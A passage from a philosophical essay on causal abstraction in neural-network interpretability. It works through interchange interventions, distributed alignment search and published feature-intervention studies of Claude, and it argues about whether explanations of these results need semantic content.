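B₂ = 1 if g₃ = g₄, and 0 otherwise

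C = 1 if y ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here 1 stands for a diamond or a smiling face, and 0 for a square or a frowning face. The table shows ordinary runs on two inputs, followed by an interchange intervention that keeps the first input but copies in g₁ and g₂ from the second run.

| Run | g₁, g₂ | g₃, g₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Answer | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two diamonds, two smiling faces | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, C = 1 |
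| Diamond and square, smiling and frowning face | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 |
| Two diamonds, two smiling faces, with g₁ and g₂ from the run above | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, C = 0 |

The network answers "yes" to both inputs when it runs normally. In the intervention, B₁ takes the value 0 from one run while B₂ keeps the value 1 from the other, so the circuit predicts a "no", and the network does answer "no". A researcher who knew only the network's answers to the two inputs could not have predicted that answer.

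All other interchange interventions succeed too. If the inputs are zeros and ones, p is 0 when the first pair match and 1 when they differ, and q does the same for the second pair. Copying a hidden pair from another input can therefore only set p or q to 0 or 1. The output y is 0 when p and q are equal and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 when they differ, so the network answers yes exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal, as the circuit requires. For the larger version, which has three shapes and so 81 possible inputs, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked the result by computer over 6,561 combinations of an input with one source of copied values and 531,441 combinations with two.

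This example also shows all three operations. The circuit omits k₁ to k₄, merges g₁ and g₂ into one variable, and counts the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) as a single value of B₁. Those two states occur when the first pair is a diamond then a square, or a square then a diamond, and the order never affects the answer. Saying that the network answered no because g₁ was 1 and g₂ was 0 would invite the same misunderstanding as saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson.

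### Which states the map may cover

Nothing stops a researcher from setting a hidden unit to 0.001. Suppose we set the first hidden pair to (0.001, 0) and the second to (1, 0). In each pair the two numbers differ, so the rules above give B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0, and the circuit predicts a yes. But p is now 0.001 and q is 1, so

y = 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001 ≈ 0.008

and the network answers no. When p and q are both positive, the network answers yes only if the larger is at most 199 times the smaller, whereas the circuit has no such limit. Another mismatch appears if we set the first hidden pair to (1, 1) and the second to (0, 0). The numbers within each pair are equal, so the circuit again predicts a yes, but y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02.

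If the rules for B₁ and B₂ applied to every possible state, the circuit would therefore not be an abstraction of the network. But no input of zeros and ones can produce (0.001, 0) or (1, 1), so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the functions for inner variables only on states that some input produces. Their procedure runs the network and the simpler model on matching inputs, records the state of each group in the network, and pairs it with the value of the corresponding variable in the simpler model. If two inputs produce the same state but require different values, no function can map that state to both, and the proposed abstraction fails.

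We must also decide what counts as an input. The input units of this network accept any number, and with x₁ = 0.001 and x₂ = 0 the first hidden pair would be (0.001, 0). But A₁ can only be 0 or 1, so its map covers only those two values of x₁. The claim that the network implements the circuit therefore applies only to a certain range of inputs.

The restriction applies to each group separately, so every interchange intervention satisfies it, even one that combines states that no single input produces together. The restriction also narrows the explanation. Running the network shows what would happen if g₁ and g₂ were both 1, but this counterfactual has no counterpart in the circuit.

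### Translation

In the hand-built network, each variable of the circuit has its own units. In the small network that answers true only if both its inputs are true, each activation mixes the two inputs: h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂ and h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂. Copying h₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) did not make the answer true, so h₁ is not a variable for the first input. By a similar test, neither is h₂.

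Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues deal with such cases by allowing a researcher to re-describe the network before grouping its variables. A translation is a function τ that gives each setting of the old variables exactly one setting of some new variables, and the reverse, so that no information disappears. Mathematicians call such a function a bijection. If F is the rule that computes the old variables from one another, the rule for the new variables is

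F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

where v* is a setting of the new variables and τ⁻¹ is the translation back. In other words, the rule converts the new values into old ones, applies the network's own rule and converts the result again. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that a translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. The two are equivalent descriptions of the same causal process, at the same level of detail.

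For the small network, the useful translation is a rotation by 20 degrees:

r₁ = 0.94 h₁ + 0.34 h₂

r₂ = −0.34 h₁ + 0.94 h₂

Apart from rounding, r₁ equals x₁ and r₂ equals x₂. In the new variables the output, h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, becomes 1.28 r₁ + 0.60 r₂ − 1.8. On the input (0, 1), r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1. Replacing r₁ with its value from the input (1, 1), which is 1, raises the output to 0.08 and changes the answer to true, whereas the same intervention on h₁ failed.

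In terms of the original units, setting r₁ to 1 and leaving r₂ alone is not the same as setting h₁ or h₂ to a number. It replaces the formulas of both:

h₁ = 0.94 − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 + 0.94 x₂

Both units still respond to x₂, but no longer to x₁. If any replacement of formulas counted as an intervention, the word would lose its usual meaning. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore require the replacements to behave like ordinary settings of variables in two respects. Setting two different variables must have the same effect in either order, and setting one variable twice must have the same effect as making only the later setting. Settings of r₁ and r₂ meet both requirements. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 fails the second, because doing it twice restores the original value.

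### Abstraction under translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard combine translation and grouping in one definition. Let 𝒞 be a class of permitted translations, for example all rotations. H is an abstraction under translation of L, relative to 𝒞, if

H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L) for some τ in 𝒞.

A researcher first uses a permitted translation to re-describe the activations as new variables, then groups those variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation. The small network implements a model with one variable for each input and an output that is true when both are true, but only if 𝒞 includes the rotation.

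The definition deliberately does not fix 𝒞. Most interpretability researchers assume that linear functions such as rotations are enough, and Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful examples from arithmetic, game playing and the recall of facts. They also cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, and that store symbol and position in a way no linear translation can separate. Nobody had yet shown the same for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The wider the class, the more algorithms a network implements, and a later section discusses the drastic effects of a class without limits.

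### Searching for the map

Reading the weights of a trained network doesn't reveal whether it implements the circuit. In the earliest tests of causal abstraction, researchers tried one set of neurons after another for each variable. This takes a lot of computation and cannot work if the variables are spread over overlapping sets of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find a suitable rotation instead.

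The researcher chooses a layer of the network, a simpler model and the number of dimensions for each of the simpler model's inner variables. For the task with two pairs, each example in the search consists of a main input and one or two source inputs. The search rotates the layer's activations on all of them. In the main run it then overwrites the dimensions assigned to B₁ with their values from one source input, and those assigned to B₂ with their values from another. Finally it rotates the result back and lets the rest of the network run. If R is the rotation and h the layer's activations, the new activations are

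R⁻¹(P₀Rh_main + P₁Rh_source 1 + P₂Rh_source 2)

P₁ keeps only the dimensions assigned to B₁, P₂ only those assigned to B₂, and P₀ the remaining ones.

The matching intervention on the circuit gives the correct answer for that example. At first the rotation is arbitrary, and the network often gives a different answer. The search uses gradient descent, the method also used to train networks, to adjust the rotation so that the network assigns more probability to the circuit's answer. The search changes only the rotation, not the network or the circuit.

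In this form of the method, researchers have to find the right number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to the language model Alpaca, replaces the trial and error with an additional set of adjustable numbers between 0 and 1, each controlling how much one dimension takes part in the intervention.

### How the score works

Researchers judge the rotation by its interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. This is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer that the simpler model predicts:

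IIA = (interventions with matching answers) / (interventions tested)

If every source input is the same as the main input, the interventions change nothing in the network, and IIA only measures how often the network's ordinary output matches the simpler model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats a score of 1 for every variable as evidence that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. However, the score compares only outputs, while the equation for exact transformation also requires the inner variables to agree.

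A mistaken hypothesis can still score close to 1. In the small network with h₁ and h₂, suppose a researcher takes h₁ to be the variable for the first input. h₁ can be copied from a run on any of the four inputs into a run on any of the four, which gives 16 cases. Fifteen give the predicted answer, and the only failure is the copy from (1, 1) into (0, 1). The IIA is then about 94%, although the correct variable is r₁, for which all 16 succeed. If the researcher had tested mainly inputs whose second number is 0, the score for h₁ would have been even closer to 100%, because the network answers false on those inputs whatever value of h₁ is copied in.

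Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat IIA as one of a family of scores. These scores differ in how they measure the similarity of two results, how often each intervention occurs in the test, and how they combine the individual comparisons. IIA measures whether the outputs match exactly and averages the results. An earlier proposal uses the largest discrepancy instead, so a single large mismatch gives a poor score.

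### What the search found

For the task with two pairs, Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched each of the trained network's three layers for three simpler models, which all solve the task but have different inner variables. The table gives the highest IIA for each across the sizes the researchers tried.

| Inner variables of the simpler model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair match, and whether the second pair match | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
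| Whether the first pair match | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

With a learned rotation, the circuit with variables for both pairs reached a perfect score in layer 1. Without one, the best score for the same circuit and layer was 0.60 with groups of neighbouring neurons, and 0.73 with the assignment of whole neurons closest to the learned rotation. So the network's layer 1 contains variables that behave like B₁ and B₂, but they are not sets of neurons. The nearly perfect score for the model with a single variable is consistent with this, because that model is the same circuit without B₂. In layers 2 and 3 the scores fall towards 0.5, perhaps because the network has already combined the two comparisons.

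These figures are the best of three searches, measured on the same interventions that the search used to adjust the rotation. A flexible search might have exploited accidents in the network. To check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights, which got half of the answers right. The search could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it raised it further as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input. The trained networks in the table had hidden layers of 16 or 32 units and inputs of at least 16 numbers, so such accidents are unlikely to explain a score of 1.00.

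Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the part of layer 1 that corresponds to "the first pair match" merely stored the two objects and left the comparison for later. Copying that part would have transferred the right answer in either case. They therefore learned a second rotation within it to look for a smaller part that behaves like a variable for the first object. The best IIA was 0.51. They conclude that the network had computed the relation and had not just stored the objects.

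Geiger, Wu and colleagues obtained a different result with BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. A variable for whether one word entails the other reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But the part of the layer matched to this variable could be split almost perfectly into separate parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They describe it as a data structure holding two words. It passed the test for an entailment variable because copying the identities of both words also copies whether one entails the other.

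### Where words with meaning appear

A claim of causal abstraction has the following ingredients. The middle column shows each of them for the hand-built network, unless it mentions another.

| Ingredient | Example | Words with meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Variables, values and functions of the detailed model | x₁ to x₄, g₁ to g₄, k₁ to k₄ and y, with their weights | none |
| Variables, values and functions of the simpler model | A₁ to A₄, B₁, B₂ and C, with three XNOR gates | in names only, such as "the first pair match" for B₁ |
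| Map for the inputs | Aᵢ = xᵢ for the values 0 and 1 | in descriptions only, such as "1 stands for a diamond" |
| Map for the output | C = 1 if y ≤ 0 | in descriptions only, such as "1 stands for yes" |
| Class of permitted translations, and the one chosen | rotations, and the rotation by 20 degrees in the small network | none |
| Grouping of the variables | g₁ and g₂ for B₁ | none |
| Maps for the inner variables | (0, 0) gives 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0 | none |
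| Interventions, and their translation ω | copying g₁ and g₂ corresponds to copying B₁ | in descriptions of the inputs only |
| Condition of agreement | τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(Hⱼ) | none |
| Score, if agreement is not perfect | IIA over a chosen set of inputs | in descriptions of the inputs only |

The function for B₁ tests whether the values of A₁ and A₂ are equal, but this does not make it an exception, because a list of four cases defines it just as well: it gives 1 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Similarly, when Lorenz and Tull use the word "semantics" in their formal definitions, they mean the set of values that a model assigns to each variable and the mathematical process that it assigns to each mechanism, not what a state is about.

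Geiger, Wu and colleagues observe that people settle the maps for inputs and outputs when they decide how to train and use a network, but have to discover the maps for inner variables by experiment. In the larger hand-built network, for instance, the designers decided that the numbers (−0.812, 0.456) would stand for a square. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise assume that inputs and outputs already have content when they ask how B₁ and B₂ could come to mean anything.

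The experiment on the trained network did not even need that assumption. Its "objects" were random lists of numbers that didn't represent shapes or faces. To work out the circuit's prediction for an intervention, Geiger, Wu and colleagues only needed to know which lists were identical.

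## Removing the meanings from a published explanation

Most of the networks described so far were small or learned tasks that researchers had designed for them. An explanation of a commercial language model is a harder test because it refers to cities and states at almost every step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that it gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, without writing down the intermediate step. We can replace the labels in their explanation with numbers and check which of its counterfactuals remain.

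### What the experiment changed

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. To get units that are easier to label, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model, which imitates Claude's neurons with 30 million units called features, few of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method in detail.

The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. The two can support different labels. One feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers labelled it "say Austin" because its main effect on this prompt is to promote that token. Several others respond to different things connected with Texas, such as the state's law and government, and the researchers grouped them into a "Texas" cluster. They also formed clusters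 for "Dallas", "state", "capital" and "say a capital". In the replacement model, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the capital features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin".

All this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues also tested the explanation in Claude itself. They fixed the labels and clusters before measuring any effects, then inhibited one cluster at a time by setting its activations to −2 times their original values. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* show that inhibiting the Texas cluster cut the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6%. Inhibiting the Dallas cluster turned off the Texas cluster, and Claude's most likely answers became the capitals of other states, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting the "state" cluster had little effect,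 leaving "Austin" at 91%.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran similar prompts about other cities and found the features that took the place of the Texas cluster. They then activated those features on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas cluster as before.

| City in the other prompt | Features activated | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
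| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The Constantinople result is more informative than the Sacramento one. Claude gave Sacramento a probability of 33% when the researchers only inhibited the Dallas features, whereas nothing in the Dallas prompt suggests the Byzantine Empire. The three places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit that handles this prompt.

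Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. They also acknowledge that the replacement model captures Claude only partly and that the labels are very rough. The Dallas features promote "Austin" directly as well as through Texas. The method holds the activations before a chosen layer at fixed values, which forces the direct internal effects there to match the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's final output.

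### The same explanation with numbers

Each feature already has a numbered position in the replacement model's list, so a cluster can be written as a list of those positions. Let G₁ be the list for "Dallas", G₂ for "state", G₃ for "capital", G₄ for "Texas", G₅ for "say a capital" and G₆ for "say Austin". G₇ to G₁₁ are the lists for the five substitutes, in the order of the table above. The Dallas prompt becomes string 1, whose tokens the network handles as numbers rather than words.

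| Explanation with meanings | Explanation with numbers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas made Claude think of Texas. | On string 1, had G₁ been at −2 times its value, G₄ would have been at 0% of its value. | The counterfactual |
| The word "capital" made Claude prepare to name a capital. | Had G₃ been at −2 times its value, G₅ would have been at 5% of its value or less. | The counterfactual |
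| Claude answered "Austin" because it had thought of Texas. | Had G₄ been at −2 times its value, the probability of "Austin" would have been 6%. | The counterfactual |
| Had Claude thought of California, it would have answered "Sacramento". | Had G₄ been at −2 times its value and G₇ active at strength 2, the probability of "Sacramento" would have been 97%. | The counterfactual |
| Claude would have named the capital of whatever place it had thought of. | Five statements like the last one, for G₇ to G₁₁ | The five cases tested, and no others |
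| Claude reasoned in two steps. | G₄ depends on G₁, and the output depends on G₄. | The dependence, without the word "reasoned" |
| Claude was right about where Dallas is. | None | Nothing, but this is not a counterfactual |

Removing the meanings keeps every counterfactual that the researchers tested. The explanation no longer includes a generalisation about places they didn't test, or the idea that Claude got something right. Defenders of content think the explanation is worse without these, partly because it can no longer account for error, but the experiment established neither of them.

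The numbered version is more accurate in one respect. "Had Claude not thought of Texas" suggests a run in which the Texas features are inactive, but the experiment set them to −2 times their original value. Setting them to 0 might have had a smaller effect.

This matters for the two-step claim because a chain of causes can break when its links involve different contrasts. Inhibiting G₁ lowered G₄ to zero, but the test of G₄'s own effect used −2 times its value, so the two results don't by themselves show that G₁ affects the answer through G₄. Inhibiting G₁ did change the answer, but this effect could have run partly through the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The substitutions replaced G₄ while leaving G₁ near its normal level, and the answer still changed, so the shortcut was evidently too weak to keep "Austin" in first place. A reader who works only with the labels could easily overlook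 the gap between the two results, because "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" sounds complete.

The numbered version removes only one of the limits that Lindsey and colleagues list, which is that the labels are rough. The replacement model is just as imperfect as before, and the explanation still covers a single prompt on which the method happened to work.

### Spiders and ants

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identify internal states by the words those states dispose the model to produce, rather than relying on people to label features. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, their method calculates a vector that captures how small changes to the layer's activations affect the token's score, at that point or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. A state lies close to the vector for "spider" if it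 tends to make the model output "spider" at some point, even if the model doesn't do so on this occasion.

Their prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". The word "spider" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the middle layers. The researchers then exchanged "spider" for "ant". If h is the layer's activations, v_s and v_a are the vectors for the two tokens, and c_s and c_a measure how much of each vector h contains, the new activations are

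h + (c_a − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_a) v_a

If h contained 3 units of v_s and 0.5 of v_a, for example, the intervention would subtract 2.5 units of v_s and add 2.5 of v_a. The rest of h stays the same. After the exchange, the model's top answer was "6".

Stated without meanings, the result is that swapping the amounts of two numbered vectors when the model processes a certain string changes the top output from one token to another. The names "spider" and "ant" are unnecessary because the method identifies each vector by its effect on a token's score, which doesn't depend on what the token refers to. In Gurnee and colleagues' larger test, with 50 prompts and substitutes drawn at random from the same category, the swap produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The expected answers came from knowledge about animals and countries, but a list of 50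 tokens would have been enough to score the trials.

Another of their experiments shows that a label can even mislead. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Anyone who described the intervention as making the model believe that the passage was French would have expected it to continue in French. A list of the outputs that depend on the vector gives no reason to expect that. A defender of content can reasonably answer that another state still represented the language as Spanish, but finding that out takes further interventions.

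### Why the test never consults a meaning

Both rewritings worked for the same reason. The researchers changed some activations to values that they had written down or copied from another run, and then compared tokens or probabilities. No step used the activations' meanings. If we assigned other meanings to the same activations, or none at all, every experiment would come out the same. On the interventionist reading, the counterfactual is true exactly when the experiment has the outcome it predicts, so its truth can't depend on what the activations mean.

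The argument is only about what makes the counterfactuals true. The states may well have meanings, and an explanation that mentions those meanings may be better than one that doesn't.

A practical difficulty in interpretability research supports the argument. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's point that two distinct contents can share one vehicle. Changing the vehicle then changes the bearer of both contents, so the result cannot show which one mattered. Williams and colleagues report a similar criticism, that a method which repeatedly erases directions from a network's activations cannot separate the meaning researchers have in mind from another that accompanies it. Neither work concludes that researchers should give up on meaning. *Representation in large language models* treats the difficulty as a practical one and expects explanations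 that appeal to representations to flourish.

Geiger, Harding and Icard follow a long tradition in which a state gets its content partly from its causal role, that is, from its causes and effects. They infer that content depends on which algorithm the system implements. If so, we must be able to describe the causal structure without relying on the contents it is supposed to explain, or the account would be circular.

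### Fodor, Stich and Egan

The main premise is much older than interpretability research. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it the formality condition in a 1980 paper, *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*. He argued that if thinking is computation, mental processes can respond only to the form of a mental representation, not to its truth or reference. He illustrated this with a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that answered questions and carried out commands about a set of toy blocks. The blocks did not exist, so everything the program "believed" about them was false, but this made no difference to how it ran.

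Fodor wanted to keep content, because he thought psychology needs to describe people by what they believe and want. He took the formality condition to require only that thoughts which such a psychology treats as different in content also differ in form. By that standard, a psychologist could speak of Texas and California when describing Claude, since the two correspond to different features.

Stephen Stich went further in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). His syntactic theory of mind pairs a person's internal states with uninterpreted formal objects, such as strings of symbols, so that the formal relations between the objects mirror the causal relations between the states. Psychologists would then state their laws using only the formal objects. The numbered explanation of the Dallas case has the same form.

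One of Stich's reasons was that content is vague. He described an elderly woman, Mrs T, who had lost much of her memory. She still said that President McKinley had been assassinated, but she could no longer say whether he was dead or what an assassination is. There is no clear answer to whether she believed this, although there are plenty of facts about the state that made her say it. The Texas cluster raises a milder version of the problem. Its features respond to different Texan matters, and one can argue about whether their joint activity amounts to a thought of Texas. We can report that "Austin" fell to 6% without settling this. But vagueness alone is a weak reason to give up a term, since "capital" and "mountain" also have unclear cases and we still use them in explanations.

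Frances Egan takes a more conciliatory view in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and in her book *Deflating Mental Representation*. She accepts that brains contain representations. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) summarises her position as holding that representations are real information-processing mechanisms, but that the contents scientists ascribe to them only help people to follow the explanation. Whatever is explanatory in the content can be stated mathematically. Egan calls the ascribed content a gloss. Her standard example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which a mechanism smooths the pattern of light on the retina and calculates how sharply the brightness changes. We say it detects edges, and in our surroundings sharp changes in brightness usually come from edges. The mechanism would calculate the same function in a world where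 those changes came from something else.

The gloss shows how the formal explanation answers the question being asked. Marr's theory was meant to explain how we see, and a formula for smoothing light doesn't obviously do that until someone mentions edges. Similarly, a person who asks how Claude knew the capital of Texas won't recognise "G₄ depends on G₁" as an answer without being told what the lists are.

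Egan's view gives only limited support to a fully uninterpreted explanation. She treats the mathematical description as essential, and taking physical states to stand for numbers is itself a kind of interpretation. On her account, we can remove the reference to Texas from the explanation of Claude's answer, but not the mathematical description.

### Identical networks in different surroundings

A thought experiment about duplicates also shows that the explanation doesn't need semantic content. Suppose two companies buy copies of the small network that outputs true only if both its inputs are true. One installs its copy in a car, where the first input is 1 when the door is shut and the second is 1 when the driver has fastened the seat belt. The other installs its copy in a greenhouse, where the first input is 1 when the soil is dry and the second is 1 when the tank has water. Because the weights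 are the same, setting the rotated variable r₁ to 1 on the input (0, 1) changes the output to true in both the car and the greenhouse.

Many theories of content tie the meaning of a state to its causes in the environment or to the use it was designed for. On such theories, r₁ means "the door is shut" in the car and "the soil is dry" in the greenhouse. Yet the same counterfactuals about the activations and the output are true of both copies, so stating them doesn't require the meanings.

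The same holds for a language model. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet that looks just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes is not water. We can imagine that its inhabitants have written exactly the same texts as we have and trained an identical copy of Claude on them. Their word "Texas" refers to a place on their planet, so on these theories their copy's Texas features are about that place. Inhibiting those features would still lower the probability of "Austin" to 6%. Stich used a similar argument about a physical replica of a person to defend what he called the principle of autonomy, that psychology should consider only differences in a person's present internal state.

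Some philosophers deny that content depends on the environment. If a state's content depends only on its causal role inside the system, duplicates have the same contents, and the thought experiment fails. But then the complete causal description determines the content, so adding the content to that description cannot change any counterfactual. Adding it might still improve the explanation, just as "red" explains the bird's pecking better than the exact shade does.

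The result also depends on how we describe the output. Both copies of Claude produce the token "Austin", but only ours names the capital of Texas, because the other names a city on another planet. So if we want to explain why Claude named the capital of Texas, we are explaining something only our copy did. The thought experiment shows that counterfactuals about activations and tokens don't need content, but it does not by itself show that activations and tokens are the only things worth explaining.

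### Choosing the inputs

Someone might object that the replacement values seem to depend on what a prompt means. They came from a prompt about Oakland, which Lindsey and colleagues chose because they wanted a different state and Oakland is in California.

A file with the text of the Dallas prompt and the five other prompts, the lists of feature numbers and the strengths would be enough to repeat the experiment, and a technician who couldn't read English could run it. For the Oakland case, the technician wouldn't need an answer key. The network completes the Oakland prompt with "Sacramento", so the technician could check whether it completes the Dallas prompt with the same token after the substitution.

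The meanings can also be removed from a larger experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, though this looks harder. They took sixteen questions, such as what the capital of a country is or which continent it lies on, and exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another. They made twelve exchanges for each question, and 76 of the 192 trials gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101. Working out the expected answers takes some knowledge of the world, but the result is a list of 192 tokens, and the same list would have given the same score if it had been produced by chance.

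How researchers chose their inputs is thus part of the experiment's history and does not affect what the network does with them. However, a list of inputs covers only the strings on it, and defenders of content reply that a good explanation should cover an open-ended class of inputs that nobody could list.

### Meaning as an aid to discovery

Still, describing the features in terms of Texas probably contributed to the research's success. Claude's replacement model has 30 million features, and nobody would have thought to inhibit those particular ones together without noticing that they all related to Texas. A program could test groups of features and keep those with large effects, but there are far too many possible groups to test.

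Andrew Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* develops this idea into an account of what talk of representation does in neuroscience. Richmond asks us to imagine finding an unknown computer on a beach. To understand it, we would guess that it adds numbers, think of its electrical pulses as ones and zeros, and look for parts that behave like logic gates. Thinking of the pulses as numbers lets us use ready-made models from arithmetic and logic, and we can then check whether the machine's causes and effects have the structure of one of these models. His real example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon. Scholars describe its gears in astronomical terms, and when they disagree about a certain pin and slot, they argue over which astronomical relationship it represents in order to find out how the part works.

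On this account, scientists borrow a structure from the world outside a system and propose it as a model of the causes inside. They don't need to know what representation is, or whether the system has any. Richmond points out that his account would be hopeless as a definition of representation, because a mouse's brain would then represent every computer program that navigates in a similar way. He doesn't deny that representation is a real property, but he thinks we can understand how these explanations work without deciding whether it is.

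The Dallas case fits this well. In a simple model from geography, a city determines a state and the state determines a capital. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar structure in Claude and confirmed it by intervention. After that, their finding can be stated without the geography. They designed their method to find features without a hypothesis in advance, so they did not start from a guess about Texas. But they report that the raw diagrams were of little use until they had built an interface for exploring and labelling them. With it, a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes.

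Egan and Richmond agree that content is not part of the causal structure, but they disagree about how much scientists could do without it. Egan treats content as part of a gloss that lies outside the theory proper. Richmond objects that scientists use talk of representation at every stage of building a theory. A researcher who refused to use it would keep all the counterfactuals that others had established, but would probably discover few new ones.

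Even if the geographical meanings of Claude's features play no part in producing "Austin", they help us find those features. Richmond suggests that evolution and design tend to build the structure of the environment into the systems they shape. Training could do the same to a language model, because a network that has to predict a lot of text about cities, states and capitals will do better if its internal states depend on one another in ways that match how those places are related. This would explain why meanings are a good guide to the causes inside a network, even if they are not causes themselves.

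## Arguments that content does explanatory work

Many philosophers accept that every tested counterfactual about the Dallas prompt still holds when numbers replace "Texas" and "Austin" in the explanation. But they object that the numbered explanation is worse, or that it explains something else. They disagree about what it leaves out.

### Explaining a correct answer

A person who asks how Claude got the capital of Texas right wants to know more than why it produced a certain token. Tyler Burge and Christopher Peacocke developed this line of thought in the 1980s and 1990s, in their work on computational psychology. Applied to Claude, the argument runs as follows:

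1. We want to explain why Claude answered correctly.
2. An answer is correct because of what the question and the answer mean, and because of how the world is.
3. An explanation that mentions only activations and tokens shows why Claude produced the token "Austin". It would be just as good if "Austin" named some other city.
4. So this explanation does not explain why the answer was correct. To do that, we have to mention content.

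Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, adopts a similar principle from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that if what we want to explain involves the outside world, the explanation has to involve it too.

Step 3 is right, as the example of the identical copy of Claude on another planet showed. But an explanation of the correct answer could combine a description of how the activations led to "Austin" with the facts that the question is about the capital of Texas and that "Austin" names that city. This explanation attributes meaning to the question and the answer, but not to anything in between.

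This reply is inadequate as it stands, because it would also explain why a clock with its hands stuck at three is right when it happens to be three. Claude doesn't get capitals right by luck. Explaining why its answers tend to agree with the facts requires some connection between its internal states and the places the questions are about.

Frances Egan, who regards content as a gloss on the theory, can supply such a connection. Heemskerk reports that Egan's scientific theory of a mechanism has three parts: the mathematical function it computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the regular correlations between its internal states and things in its surroundings. Egan holds that these are enough to explain the mechanism's successes and occasional failures. One such correlation in Claude is that the Texas features are usually active when the text is about Texas. This isn't yet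 content, because a correlation can't be true or false.

Heemskerk objects that there are too many correlations. Faces usually appear with hands, for instance, but hands play no part in recognising faces. A list of correlations is therefore not enough, but experimenters can find the relevant ones without mentioning content, by showing faces without hands and seeing whether recognition suffers.

### Inputs that nobody could list

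People can ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas in countless wordings and in many languages. Those strings of tokens share a meaning but have no common form, so a list of them would not explain how Claude handles them all.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think causal abstraction gives us everything we could want for explaining one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. But we rarely want only that. Researchers see a small sample of what a model does, and many tasks, such as summarising a text, have no exact boundaries. They give the example of a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers. Everyone would regard this as the same task whether the price was in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, although no definition of the task needs to mention currencies.

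This is a good reason to describe the inputs by their meaning. It is a weaker reason to give meanings to internal states, because a claim about activations can also cover an unlimited class of inputs. For example, we could claim that inhibiting G₄ lowers the probability of "Austin" on any string where the clusters G₄ and G₅ are at least half as active as on the Dallas prompt. Nobody has tested this claim and it may be false, but it covers far more strings than anyone could list.

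A practical disadvantage is that we have to run the network on a particular string to find out whether the claim covers it. With a claim about "questions that depend on knowing that Dallas is in Texas", we can tell beforehand which strings it covers, though this helps only if the resulting predictions are right.

### A reply to Egan from neuroscience

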